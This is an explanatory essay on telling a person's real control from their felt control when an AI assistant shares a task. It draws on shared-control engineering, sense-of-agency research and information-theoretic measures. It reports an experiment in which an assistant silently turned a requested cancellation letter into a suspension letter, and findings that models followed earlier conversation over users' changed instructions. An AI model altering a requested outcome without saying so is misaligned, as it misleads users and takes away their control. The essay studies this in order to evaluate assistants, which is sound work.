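# How to tell real human control from felt control when an AI assistant shares the work

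## Real control, felt control and shared control

Many tools now carry out part of an action that a person begins. Software steadies a mouse pointer for someone with a tremor, a robot arm straightens the path that a joystick gives it, and a language model finishes a sentence or books a flight. Engineers call it shared control when the person's and the machine's inputs together determine the action or its outcome. Psychologists, mostly working separately, have studied the sense of agency, which is a person's experience of causing and steering events. Anyone who evaluates an assistant needs both subjects, because an assistant can change both how much control a person has and how much they feel, not necessarily in the same direction.

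A woman moves the pointer towards Send in a dialogue box that also has a Cancel button, and the pointer drifts the last few centimetres onto Send by itself. Afterwards she might say "it worked", "I felt in control" or "I was in control". "It worked" means that she got the outcome she wanted, which is true. "I felt in control" describes her experience, and she is the best authority on that. "I was in control" is a claim about where the pointer would have gone if she had wanted Cancel. If the software pulls every pointer to Send, she had almost no control over the choice, even though she got what she wanted and felt in control.

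Real control is the extent to which an outcome depends on what the person wants and does, as shown by what would change if they wanted or did otherwise. Felt control is the person's experience or belief that they are causing and steering what happens. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a literature review, defines control more narrowly. It notes that researchers often conflate agency with control, and uses "agency" for initiating an intention and "control" for the operational means of executing it. Real control as defined here depends on every step from intention to outcome, so a failure at any step reduces it.

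### The four combinations

Since real and felt control can each be high or low, there are four cases.

| | High felt control | Low felt control |
|---|---|---|
| **High real control** | Typing on an ordinary keyboard | Answering a question with one's own fingers and crediting somebody else |
| **Low real control** | Pressing a crossing button that does nothing | Riding in a driverless train |

The crossing button example comes from *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016), which cites a survey of New York crossings where timers change most of the lights and pedestrians rarely notice that their presses have no effect. Moore also describes how the sociologist Henslin played dice with St Louis cab drivers in the 1960s and saw them throw hard for high numbers and gently for low ones. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate one's control the illusion of control.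 In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) describe it as common when people work with automated systems. They think that an operator who feels in charge may stay engaged enough to notice when the system fails, and that designers have to weigh this benefit against the obvious ethical problem.

People can also control something without feeling that they do, and experimenters can easily produce this effect. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys while a second person's fingers lay on top of theirs. The students believed that they were reading the other person's unconscious muscle movements, but that person was a confederate of the experimenters who heard none of the questions and made no relevant movements. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly,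 yet attributed 37% of the influence over the answers to the confederate. Similarly, a dowser turns the forked stick with small wrist movements but reports that it moved by itself.

A person can cause something without controlling it. A pendulum on a chain tends to swing the way its holder expects, especially when the holder is trying to prevent it. The holder causes this movement, but it hardly depends on what the holder wants, so it is a poor example of real control. The key-press study is a better example, because a student who had decided to press the other key would have given the other answer.

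According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people rarely have a vivid experience of agency and notice it mainly when an action goes wrong. Someone whose tool works perfectly may therefore have little to report about control.

### How a person and a machine share a task

Engineers disagree about what counts as shared control. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) builds on this distinction. It defines shared control as human and robot acting together, in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition: a human gives input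 to an intelligent robot, and the system combines the actions of both towards shared goals.

The simplest way to combine them is to take a weighted average, which Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation*, call policy blending. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write the rule as

a_output = α·a_robot + (1−α)·a_user

where a_user is the person's command, a_robot is the machine's command, and α is the assistance level, the machine's share of the mixture. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the machine does. The rule is still in common use. Hagenow and colleagues count input blending in 32 of the 195 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, and *SAPS* (2026) applies a fixed 50/50 blend, among other schemes, to a robot that runs on a pretrained vision-language-action model.

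In the dialogue box example, α measures the weight given to the assistant's input, but not whether the pointer goes where the woman wants. Suppose that α = 0.8, movement to the right is positive, and each party pushes at 10 pixels per step. One assistant always heads for Send. When the woman also wants Send, both push −10 and the pointer moves −10. When she wants Cancel, she pushes +10 and the pointer moves 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6, so it slides to Send against her effort. A second assistant works out her target from the way she starts to move. If she wants Send, the result is the same as before. If she wants Cancel and the assistant guesses correctly, it also pushes +10 and the pointer goes to Cancel at full speed.

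Both assistants have the same α, and on any day when she wants Send they produce the same movement. Yet with one of them she decides the outcome and with the other she does not. The assistance level is the machine's share of the command, and it says little about the person's share in the outcome until one also knows what the machine's command depends on. (With the assistant that always heads for Send, α does matter in one way: below 0.5 her push is the stronger, and she can still get to Cancel.)

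Many real systems raise α as they become more confident about the person's goal, as Collier and colleagues point out, so a confident wrong guess takes the most control away. Their own robot arm blends only the direction of movement. The joystick sets the speed except very close to the target, and the arm stays still unless the person is using the joystick. Even at α = 1, nominally full autonomy, the person therefore still decides whether the arm moves and largely how fast, but no longer where it goes.

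Language assistants propose a wording, draft a whole document, or act on an instruction, and they rarely blend anything in this sense. Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control excludes systems that only support a decision, so it would not cover proposing a wording. The broader definition given at the start does cover it, and the same question arises: would the outcome have been different if the person had wanted something different?

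Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arrange these possibilities by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant lets the agent plan and carry out the work for longer, and can comment, pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take over directly. The model and its tools stay the same throughout, which supports their view that how much autonomy an agent has is a design decision and does not simply follow from its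 capability.

These roles describe which choices a person has, but not how much those choices affect the result. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a similar point about the choice that designers most often leave to the user. It argues that keeping the final choice to use an AI-generated text does not by itself establish control over the action that the text carries out. For example, a user who gets one draft of a complaint and can only send it or not controls whether a complaint goes out, but may have very little influence on its tone and demands.

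### Where the feeling comes from

Felt control consists of a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency. The feeling is the immediate, unreflective experience of acting, which Moore describes as a background buzz. The judgement is the conclusion someone reaches afterwards about whether they caused something, and it draws on beliefs and context as well as sensation. The two can disagree. For example, a person alone in a room who gets an unexpected result from an action may not feel that they produced it, but still conclude that they must have because nobody else was there.

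*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments in which people instructed a computer, which then acted. The experiments measured the feeling of agency indirectly, through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Participants showed a feeling of agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. However, they did judge that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and the instruction was specific. Whether a user felt in control of delegated work can therefore depend on whether a study measures feeling or judgement.

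The standard explanation of felt control is the comparator model, which psychologists borrowed from research on motor control. When a person forms a goal, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to an internal model, which predicts what the person will see and feel. The brain compares this prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. When the two match, the person feels that they caused what happened, and a mismatch weakens that feeling.

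This comparison does not identify what caused the outcome. The woman at the dialogue box predicts that the pointer will reach Send, and when it does, the result matches her prediction equally well whether her hand or the software moved it. Small hidden corrections can also pass unnoticed because, as *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* explains, the mismatch has to exceed a threshold before the feeling of control goes away. People can also feel less control than they have. A pointer that lags behind the hand violates the prediction even if it goes exactly where the hand sends it, and Moore reports that people commonly judge their actions less causal when the effect comes late.

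*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the comparison may be cruder still. Participants used a pen to aim at a target on a screen, with their arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants rated their control from 0 to 100, and the ratings were high after green and lower after red, with little or no effect of where the hand had actually gone. If the brain compared results with a prediction based on the movement, a false "hit" after a bad movement should have felt wrong. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people compare the result with their goal and that the prediction is unnecessary.

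I don't think this evidence is enough to drop the comparator model. The two experiments had 16 participants each, who had almost nothing except the colour to judge by, and ratings given afterwards are closer to the judgement of agency than to the feeling of it. The authors also concede that they cannot rule out a tendency to take credit for good results. For evaluating assistants, though, all these explanations imply that an assistant can raise a person's ratings of control by delivering what they were aiming for, without giving them any actual control.

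Wegner and Wheatley explain the feeling of willing an action mainly through thoughts rather than muscles. On their account, people feel that they willed an action when the thought of it comes just before it (priority), fits it (consistency) and is its only apparent cause (exclusivity). If a tree branch kept moving on a windless day just after you thought it was about to, you would begin to feel that you were moving it. You wouldn't feel this if the branch moved before you thought of it, or if a lumberjack was shaking it.

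To test this, they had a student and a confederate rest their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. The pair moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects, stopped every half minute or so, and rated how far they had intended each stop. On some trials the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" through headphones at about the same time. Students rated these forced stops 52% intended on average, against 56% for stops they were free to make themselves. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after.

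The timing result is less secure than its fame suggests. Of the 51 students, only eight had usable ratings at all four intervals, and each interval had only 27 to 40 usable ratings. The bottom of the scale also read "I allowed the stop to happen", so a score of 52% does not mean that students claimed half the credit. Still, people gave similar ratings to stops they could choose and stops they could not, which is useful to know when testing an assistant.

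Wegner and Wheatley also argued that the experience of will is never a direct reading of what causes behaviour. One can reject that claim and still accept the narrower point, which Wegner makes elsewhere, that thinking we caused an action is different from seeing how it was produced. Covert assistance, meaning help that the person is not told about and may not notice, fits his three conditions almost exactly, because the person has the goal in mind, the result fits it, and the other cause is hidden. Visible help can have the opposite effect and lead people to give away credit for things they did themselves, as the students with the "yes" and "no" keys did.

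Moore thinks that both accounts are partly right. He favours cue integration, in which the brain combines signals from the motor system with outside evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. He cites people with schizophrenia, who have unreliable motor predictions and rely more on what they see when they judge whether an action was theirs. The same may hold for people with a tremor or a weak limb, though this is a guess. If it does, the people who most need an assistant may also be the most likely to believe they were in control when the result looks good.

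## Deciding which kind of control to test

Whether an assistant gives people control depends on whose control is meant, over what, for how long, and compared with what. Researchers often don't specify these things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction and found explicit definitions of agency or autonomy in only 58. Eighty papers dealt only with what people could materially do, 46 only with what they experienced, and 33 with both. Two teams studying the same assistant could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "agency" and both be right.

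### Whose control, and over what

The person whose control matters is usually the user, but some assistants have several users. A feeding arm in a care home serves a resident and a carer, and letting the carer set the mealtimes may give the carer more control and the resident less. The test also needs to specify what the person controls. Bennett and colleagues describe workers who gained a say over scheduling and decisions but also experienced extra stress, did unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

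Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates three levels of agency: making a decision, carrying out the action, and causing the outcome. Kong describes what people experience at each level, but we can also ask how much real control they have there. The goal behind the decision is a useful fourth level, since someone can choose freely among options that all fail to serve it.

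Suppose a man with weak hands uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup of water or a cup of coffee. He gets the drink he wants in 40 attempts out of 100 alone, and in 90 with an assistant that takes over near the cup. With the assistant, he has less control over the movement, because the arm no longer responds when he tries to approach from the left, but more control over the outcome, and perhaps over his larger goal of drinking without calling a carer. If the software recognises only cups and steers him away from biscuits, he has also lost some control over the decision.

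Devices that act directly on the body involve similar trade-offs. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from prompts that leave the decision to the user to interventions that override a movement and are hard to resist at the time.

Suppose a woman wants to decline an invitation to speak, and an assistant drafts her reply. She gives up some control over the wording and gains some over whether an answer goes out that day. If the draft says she would love to come next year, it has changed the outcome too. If a draft accepting the invitation appears before she has made up her mind, it may affect her decision. Kong argues that generative AI often influences people at this early point, by making some options stand out more and framing the trade-offs between them.

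*When History Overrides Intent* shows how much the choice of outcome matters. In an experiment, 360 people each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter supporting it with a scripted assistant. Later they withdrew and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant drafted a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not point out the change. Counting sent letters would have shown little difference between this assistant and one that complied, since 86.7% of this group sent a letter, compared with 88.3% of the group whose assistant complied. But only 11.7% of this group sent a letter that cancelled the investment. Both groups gave similarly low ratings of how much the assistant questioned their decision.

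### Over what period, and compared with what

Bennett and colleagues sort studies into interactions of a few seconds, episodes of up to a few hours, and effects over days or years. Most of the papers they reviewed concern episodes, and only 13 concern the shortest interactions. An assistant can do well over one period and badly over another. *When History Overrides Intent* includes a programmer's report of telling an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn the architecture. When he later asked for a complete class, it declined, and he was delighted. The assistant overrode him in those few minutes by following the instruction he had given for the whole project. An evaluator should choose the period before seeing the results, because it is otherwise easy to pick the one that makes the assistant look best.

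Researchers also need to choose the baseline in advance. Comparing an assistant with no assistant shows whether it helps at all, but for someone who cannot lift a cup alone, any robotic arm that sometimes succeeds will pass. Comparing it with another assistant that succeeds equally often is a better test of control. Comparing it with full automation shows whether the person's continuing input adds anything. Suppose the man only chooses water or coffee, the arm does everything else, and he gets the right drink 98 times in 100. Steering with the joystick then gives him no extra control over what he drinks. He may still want to steer. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of supported living in which doing things for themselves helped people keep their sense of self.

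Anyone who asks what would have happened if the person had wanted something else also has to decide what to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of a man who hands his wallet to a mugger. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm. But if we hold fixed that he valued his life far more than his money, he arguably could not have.

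For an assistant with a memory, the main decision is whether to hold the conversation history fixed. *When History Overrides Intent* asked five language models for messages about a dismissed employee, either offering to reinstate him or ruling it out. With no earlier conversation, the models wrote the requested message in all 130 cases. After conversations favouring the opposite course, they did so in 153 of 225. To test whether an assistant follows users who change their minds, an evaluator should keep the history and change only the latest instruction.

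### An assistant that acts only when the person errs

In another version, the assistant takes over the arm only when the man makes a mistake steering it. One day he makes none, so the assistant never moves the arm. Did he control which drink he got?

That depends on what the software treats as a mistake. One version works out which cup he is reaching for and corrects his hand if it is about to miss. He controlled the outcome, because he would have got coffee if he had wanted it. He had less control over the movement than it seemed, because the arm would have corrected any slip, even a deliberate one. In another version, the hospital has set water as the right choice, so the software treats reaching for coffee as a mistake. As with the two pointer assistants in the dialogue box example, the versions behave differently only when he wants the other drink, so their logs are identical on a day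 when he wants water.

The second version has the same structure as a thought experiment in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell in advance what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will force him to do it, for example by threatening him or manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would still be unreasonable to excuse him, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt concludes that people can be morally responsible for an action they could not have avoided.

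Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have given the sign that triggers Black. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this "flicker of freedom" response. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) builds a new example to avoid other objections. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that such stories should not change our minds at all.

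This dispute is about responsibility, so an evaluator doesn't need to settle it. Frankfurt himself says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." The twitch affects how the action comes about, but Jones performs the same action either way. He has no real control, as defined here, over which action he performs.

Jones does have control in another sense. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer associates responsibility for actions with guidance control, which does not require the freedom to do otherwise. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) summarises the idea before arguing against it. On that summary, the person's action must come from a process of their own that responds suitably to reasons, and they must see themselves as the agent of what that process produces. The man who steers to the water while the hospital's software stays idle can meet both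 conditions.

The two senses call for different measurements. Following Frankfurt, one would examine how often the assistant actually stepped in and whether the man's own steering produced the result. One can find much of this in logs, and it matters for credit and blame. To measure real control, one must assign him coffee on some trials and see which drink arrives. Error-free days with water can't replace those trials, however many there are. Testing guidance control also requires some variation, because one can learn whether his steering responds to reasons only by changing the reasons, for example by telling him that the water is dirty.

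### Knowing what a choice will do

The encyclopedia treats knowledge as a separate condition for moral responsibility. A man who takes a colleague's lunch, reasonably thinking it is his own, is much less to blame than one who knows it isn't. Control seems to require some knowledge as well. If two unlabelled buttons bring water and coffee, the man's choice of button determines which drink he gets, but he can only guess which to press. If somebody labels the buttons the wrong way round, his wish still determines the drink, but he gets the wrong one every time. To reliably get the drink he wants, he must know what each button does.

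It is enough that he can predict the consequences he cares about. He doesn't need to know how the motors work, just as a driver doesn't need to understand a gearbox.

In the investment experiment, participants could read the whole letter before sending it. The assistant corrected the letter if they said it should announce their exit, but kept the suspension if they asked only for changes of tone or wording. So control was available to anyone who noticed the problem and described it. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 still said their final intention was to cancel. It is worth testing both people who have been told what the assistant may change and people who have to find out for themselves, because the difference shows how much available control goes unused.

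### Wishes that come from the assistant

The other 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, so they got what they wanted in the end, although none of the 45 got what they had originally asked for. The 34 may have changed their minds on reading the draft, or adjusted their account to fit what they had sent. The experiment can't show which, because it recorded their final preference only after they had sent the draft. Some would probably have switched even if the assistant had followed their instruction, since 43.3% of the group whose assistant complied ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70.0% of the group that got the altered draft.

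If an assistant can create a wish and then fulfil it, a test that starts from the wish will show excellent control. Requiring the wish to be free of the assistant's influence would be too strict, because people get reasons from friends and books all the time, and someone who switches to water after hearing that the coffee is cold has lost no control. The influence is worrying when it works only because the person doesn't notice it or can't check what they are told.

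Kong proposes an experiment and predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of agency over their decisions but not change measures of agency over outcomes. The ratings might not fall, though, because someone who adopts a suggestion can sincerely say "I chose this". It is safer to record what people want before the assistant offers anything, or to compare them with people who never saw its suggestions.

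People's wishes can also adapt slowly, so a man whose arm never brings him coffee may stop wanting it. In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) discusses an old dispute about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes thought the door was no impediment until the man wanted to play. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free just by giving up the wish to leave. Berlin thought a person is free only if all the relevant doors are open, including those that nobody tries.

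Pettit uses probabilities to express the difference. Suppose the arm blocks 90% of requests for coffee and no requests for water. While the man wants coffee half the time, it blocks 45% of his requests. Once he has given up coffee, it blocks none. He is now free by Hobbes's standard, although the arm hasn't changed. He is still not free by Berlin's, which requires the chance of interference to be low for each option separately. An evaluator who follows Berlin will test options that users have stopped asking for and report each result, since an average weighted by current requests can hide a blocked option. The list needn't include every conceivable option, since people also give things up for good reasons, but it should include options that the person would have had some reason to want.

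Pettit goes further than Berlin. He argues that if open doors were enough for freedom, a person could become free by flattering the doorkeeper, so he requires interference to remain unlikely even if the doorkeeper turns hostile. For an AI assistant, the doorkeeper is anyone who can change its settings, such as a carer, an employer or the company that supplies it. Most software that a company can update remotely would probably fail this test, but an evaluator can still record who can change the settings and whether the user would learn of a change.

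### Delegation as an exercise of control

Many people would say that handing over a task is not always a loss. A man who asks for water at eight every morning, and sleeps until it arrives, has arranged what he wanted. If the robotic arm that brings it is steadier than his hand, making him steer it would give him less control over his morning. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply a related idea to vehicles that can switch between human and automated driving. They treat human control as depending on whether the system responds to human reasons, which does not require a person to be steering.

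This view seems right about outcomes and goals, provided that a different instruction would have produced a different result, the person knew what they were handing over, and they can take it back while it still matters. Willingness alone is not enough. The philosopher Enoch notes that consent changes what others are permitted to do to someone. A person who tells an assistant to do whatever it thinks best for a year has permitted a great deal but may control very little of what follows.

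Delegation can also take away more control than people expect. Bennett and colleagues found several papers in which people had less agency when they had a say in decisions but no part in carrying them out, and others that linked not carrying out the work to a loss of flexibility. One likely reason is that people make many small decisions while they act, and can't list them all beforehand.

Asking the user to confirm more often also has a drawback. In the investment experiment, one assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead. Only 60.7% of that group sent their letter, compared with 88.3% when the assistant just complied, though every letter that group sent did cancel the investment.

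### A specification to fill in

An evaluator can write these choices down before collecting any data. The entries below are for the assistant that drafts replies to invitations.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Whose control | The person who received the invitation |
| Control over what | Whether the sent reply accepts, declines or postpones; wording is a separate measure |
| Options to test | All three, including any that users rarely choose |
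| Period | One reply, then all replies over four weeks |
| Compared with | Writing alone; a second assistant that gets as many replies sent; automatic replies from a single instruction |
| Held fixed | The assistant's settings and its memory of the user; only the current wish changes |
| When the assistant may override the user | Spelling only; a change of answer counts as a loss of control |
| What the user knows | One group learns that drafts may change the answer; the other does not |
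| When the wish is recorded | Before the first draft appears, and again after sending |
| What the user has delegated | Wording, but not the answer; the user can withdraw this until the reply goes out |
| Who can change the settings | The employer and the supplier; the user gets a notice |
| Result that counts as failure | For any of the three answers, the sent reply matches the first recorded wish less often than when users write alone |

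## Measuring how much control a person has

A woman with an unsteady hand uses a joystick to send a cursor to one of two targets. She wants the left target on 80% of attempts and the right one on 20%. On her own, she hits the target she wants 75% of the time, whether it is the left or the right. Assistant A filters out most of her errors and raises her success rate to 95% for both targets. Assistant B takes no input from the joystick and always sends the cursor left, so she gets what she wants only when she wants the left target, which is 80% of the time.

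Both assistants raise her overall success rate, so a report that gave only that rate would make both look helpful. Separating her attempts by what she wanted shows how the assistants differ.

| In 100 attempts | Alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits when she wants left (80 attempts) | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| Hits when she wants right (20 attempts) | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| Overall success | 75% | 95% | 80% |
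| Contingency (ΔP) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Channel capacity, in bits | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0 |

On the left target, B even beats A. Only the target she rarely wants exposes it.

### Contingency

The simplest measure of real control is contingency, written ΔP. It is the probability of an outcome when the person aims for it, minus its probability when they aim for something else:

ΔP = P(left | aims left) − P(left | aims right)

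Alone, the woman scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With A she scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and with B she scores 1 − 1 = 0. A score of 1 means the outcome always follows her aim, and a negative score means the outcome tends to go against her aim. The formula doesn't include how often she wants each target, so an assistant can't raise the score by always choosing the target she wants most often.

It does affect how much data there is. If she makes ten attempts and chooses freely, there is an 11% chance that she never wants the right target, and then nobody can calculate ΔP.

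When there are more than two outcomes, each needs its own ΔP. Suppose an assistant that answers invitations accepts when the user wants to accept, but declines when the user wants to decline or postpone. If the three wishes are equally common, ΔP is 1 for accepting, 0.5 for declining and 0 for postponing.

### Control in bits

Information theory offers a single number for any set of outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out the definitions, which start with entropy, the uncertainty about something before one finds out what it is:

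H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows only that the woman wants left 80% of the time has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her next wish, since left is a good guess. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If X is the target she wants and Y is the target the cursor reaches, then I(X;Y) is how much an observer learns about her wish by seeing where the cursor lands. With A, the observer's uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to 0.23, so the observer learns 0.49 bits. When she steers alone, the observer learns 0.12 bits. With B, the observer learns nothing, because the cursor lands on the left whichever target she wants.

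These figures still depend on how often she wants each direction. If she always wanted left, the mutual information would be zero even with A, because there would be no uncertainty to remove. Channel capacity avoids this problem by taking the largest mutual information that any mix of wishes could produce. Here the best mix is half and half, and the capacity is 1 bit minus the entropy of her error rate. Without A, her 25% error rate has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so her capacity is 0.19 bits. With A, her 5% error rate has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so her capacity is 0.71 bits. A therefore nearly quadruples her capacity, although it less than doubles ΔP.

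Empowerment applies the same idea to actions and their consequences. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into future states of the world:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability distribution over actions. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the scale runs from zero bits, if actions have no effect, to log₂ N bits, if they can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states. If a robot arm always puts a cup on whichever of eight shelves its user picks, the user has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control.

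Empowerment is a maximum over the ways a person could act, so it measures what they could do, whether or not they do it. It therefore suits an evaluator who agrees with Isaiah Berlin that options count towards a person's freedom even if nobody uses them.

An evaluator has to decide what counts as the action. For the capacities in the table, the action is aiming at a target, so the woman's slips happen between the action and the outcome. Suppose instead that the action is the push the joystick registers, and the unassisted cursor follows every push exactly. She would then have a full bit of control alone, and A could only reduce it, because A sometimes overrides her pushes. That result is correct for her control over the movement, but it would badly mislead an evaluator who wanted to measure her control over the target.

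In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use the term goal revelation for the information that events carry about a person's goal. They prove that goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate outside small examples. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) points out that the calculation requires searching over whole sequences of actions and estimating mutual information in very large environments. The paper uses an approximation to train a coding assistant. For an email assistant, it is more practical to name a few outcomes that matter and measure how much each depends on what the user wants.

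Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a shortcut for systems already in use. It gives a lower bound on goal revelation from interaction logs, provided that they record what each user was trying to do. If p is the rate at which users reach their goal and q is the rate at which chance would satisfy it, the bound is

p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q))

For two equally common goals, q is 0.5, and the bound gives the same 0.19, 0.71 and 0 bits as before. The formula assumes that all goals are equally common. Someone who overlooked this and entered B's overall success rate of 80% would get 0.28 bits, even though B gives the woman no control. With two targets, averaging the success rates for left and right avoids this mistake. For B, those rates are 100% and 0%, so the average is 50%.

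### What these numbers leave out

Empowerment does not depend on what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals and three time steps. In one version, the person can flip seven switches unrelated to the goals but cannot reach any goal, and empowerment is 9 bits. In the other, the switches are frozen but the person can reach any of the goals, and empowerment is only 3.7 bits. Similarly, an assistant that offers dozens of fonts but no way to cancel an order would score well on this measure.

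The two measures often differ in less contrived cases too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, in which any outcome could be someone's goal. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation best in only 57.8% of the environments.

Goal revelation can also mislead, because it is just as high when every wish leads to the wrong result. In another of their examples, the person reaches the intended one of two goals 90% of the time, and the interface gives 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two outcomes, the person never reaches the intended goal, but the interface still gives 0.9 bits. ΔP distinguishes the two cases by its sign. If the woman's assistant sent the cursor to the opposite target 95% of the time, its capacity would be 0.71 bits, the same as A's, but ΔP would be −0.9.

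Measures built from success rates avoid this problem, but combining the rates can cause another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a formula by Heitzig and Potham that raises each goal's success rate to a power greater than 1 and adds the results. With a power of 2, the woman scores 1.13 alone and 1 with B. With a power of 3, she scores 0.84 alone and still 1 with B, so her score is higher with the assistant that gives her no control. Printing the success rate for every goal next to any total is safer.

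Someone who knew that an interface was swapped could easily use it by aiming left to go right, so what she could achieve depends partly on what she understands. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from how the world responds to actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the person believes it responds. If the woman thinks B works like A, her subjective empowerment is 0.71 bits and her objective empowerment is zero. If nobody has told her about a swap, she has control she can't yet use. Neither ΔP nor capacity shows which of these situations she is in, so an evaluator also needs to ask her to predict what the assistant will do.

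This measure also leaves out effort. Two assistants can both give her 0.71 bits per attempt, even if one takes two seconds and the other takes twenty and makes her wrist ache. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes dividing empowerment by the energy spent. For a person, seconds or reported strain would probably be more useful than joules. It seems better to report these separately from control than to combine them into one number, because people differ in how much effort they will accept.

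### A person's unique contribution

When a system only gives advice, the person makes the final choice, and an evaluator may want to know how much of that choice merely repeats the advice. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure for this. They call it causal responsibility, and it is the person's unique contribution: the share of uncertainty about their decisions that remains once the machine's output is known. If X is the person's choice and Y is the system's output, it is

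H(X|Y) / H(X)

A person's unique contribution is 1 if their choices are independent of the system's output and 0 if the output completely determines them. If a person chooses each of two options half the time, their choices have an entropy of 1 bit. If they also follow the system's recommendation 90% of the time, the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is that of a 90/10 split, or 0.47 bits, so their unique contribution is 0.47. This is much higher than the 10% rate at which they depart from the advice because uncertainty rises steeply with the first few exceptions.

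The numerator can be calculated from a table of results using H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of X and Y. The 2018 paper gives this formula correctly, but two later papers by the same group misprint the right-hand side as H(X,Y) − H(X), which gives wrong answers whenever the person and the system differ in how often they choose each option.

The measure gives a perfect score of 1 to a person who ignores the advice and tosses a coin, because the model assumes there is no noise and attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. It also fails for assistants that act on the person's own signals. With assistant A, the cursor goes exactly where A sends it, so knowing A's output leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, and the woman's unique contribution is zero. Yet the cursor reaches the target she wants 95% of the time. The formula attributes all the information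 about her wish to the machine because it passed through the machine.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case where unique contribution differs from real control in another way. At an Israeli dairy, an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk tank is empty, and he presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and causes a false alert. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is still empty 99.8% of the time. Checking it costs 750 shekels in lost production, so he does best to obey every alert, which makes his unique contribution zero.

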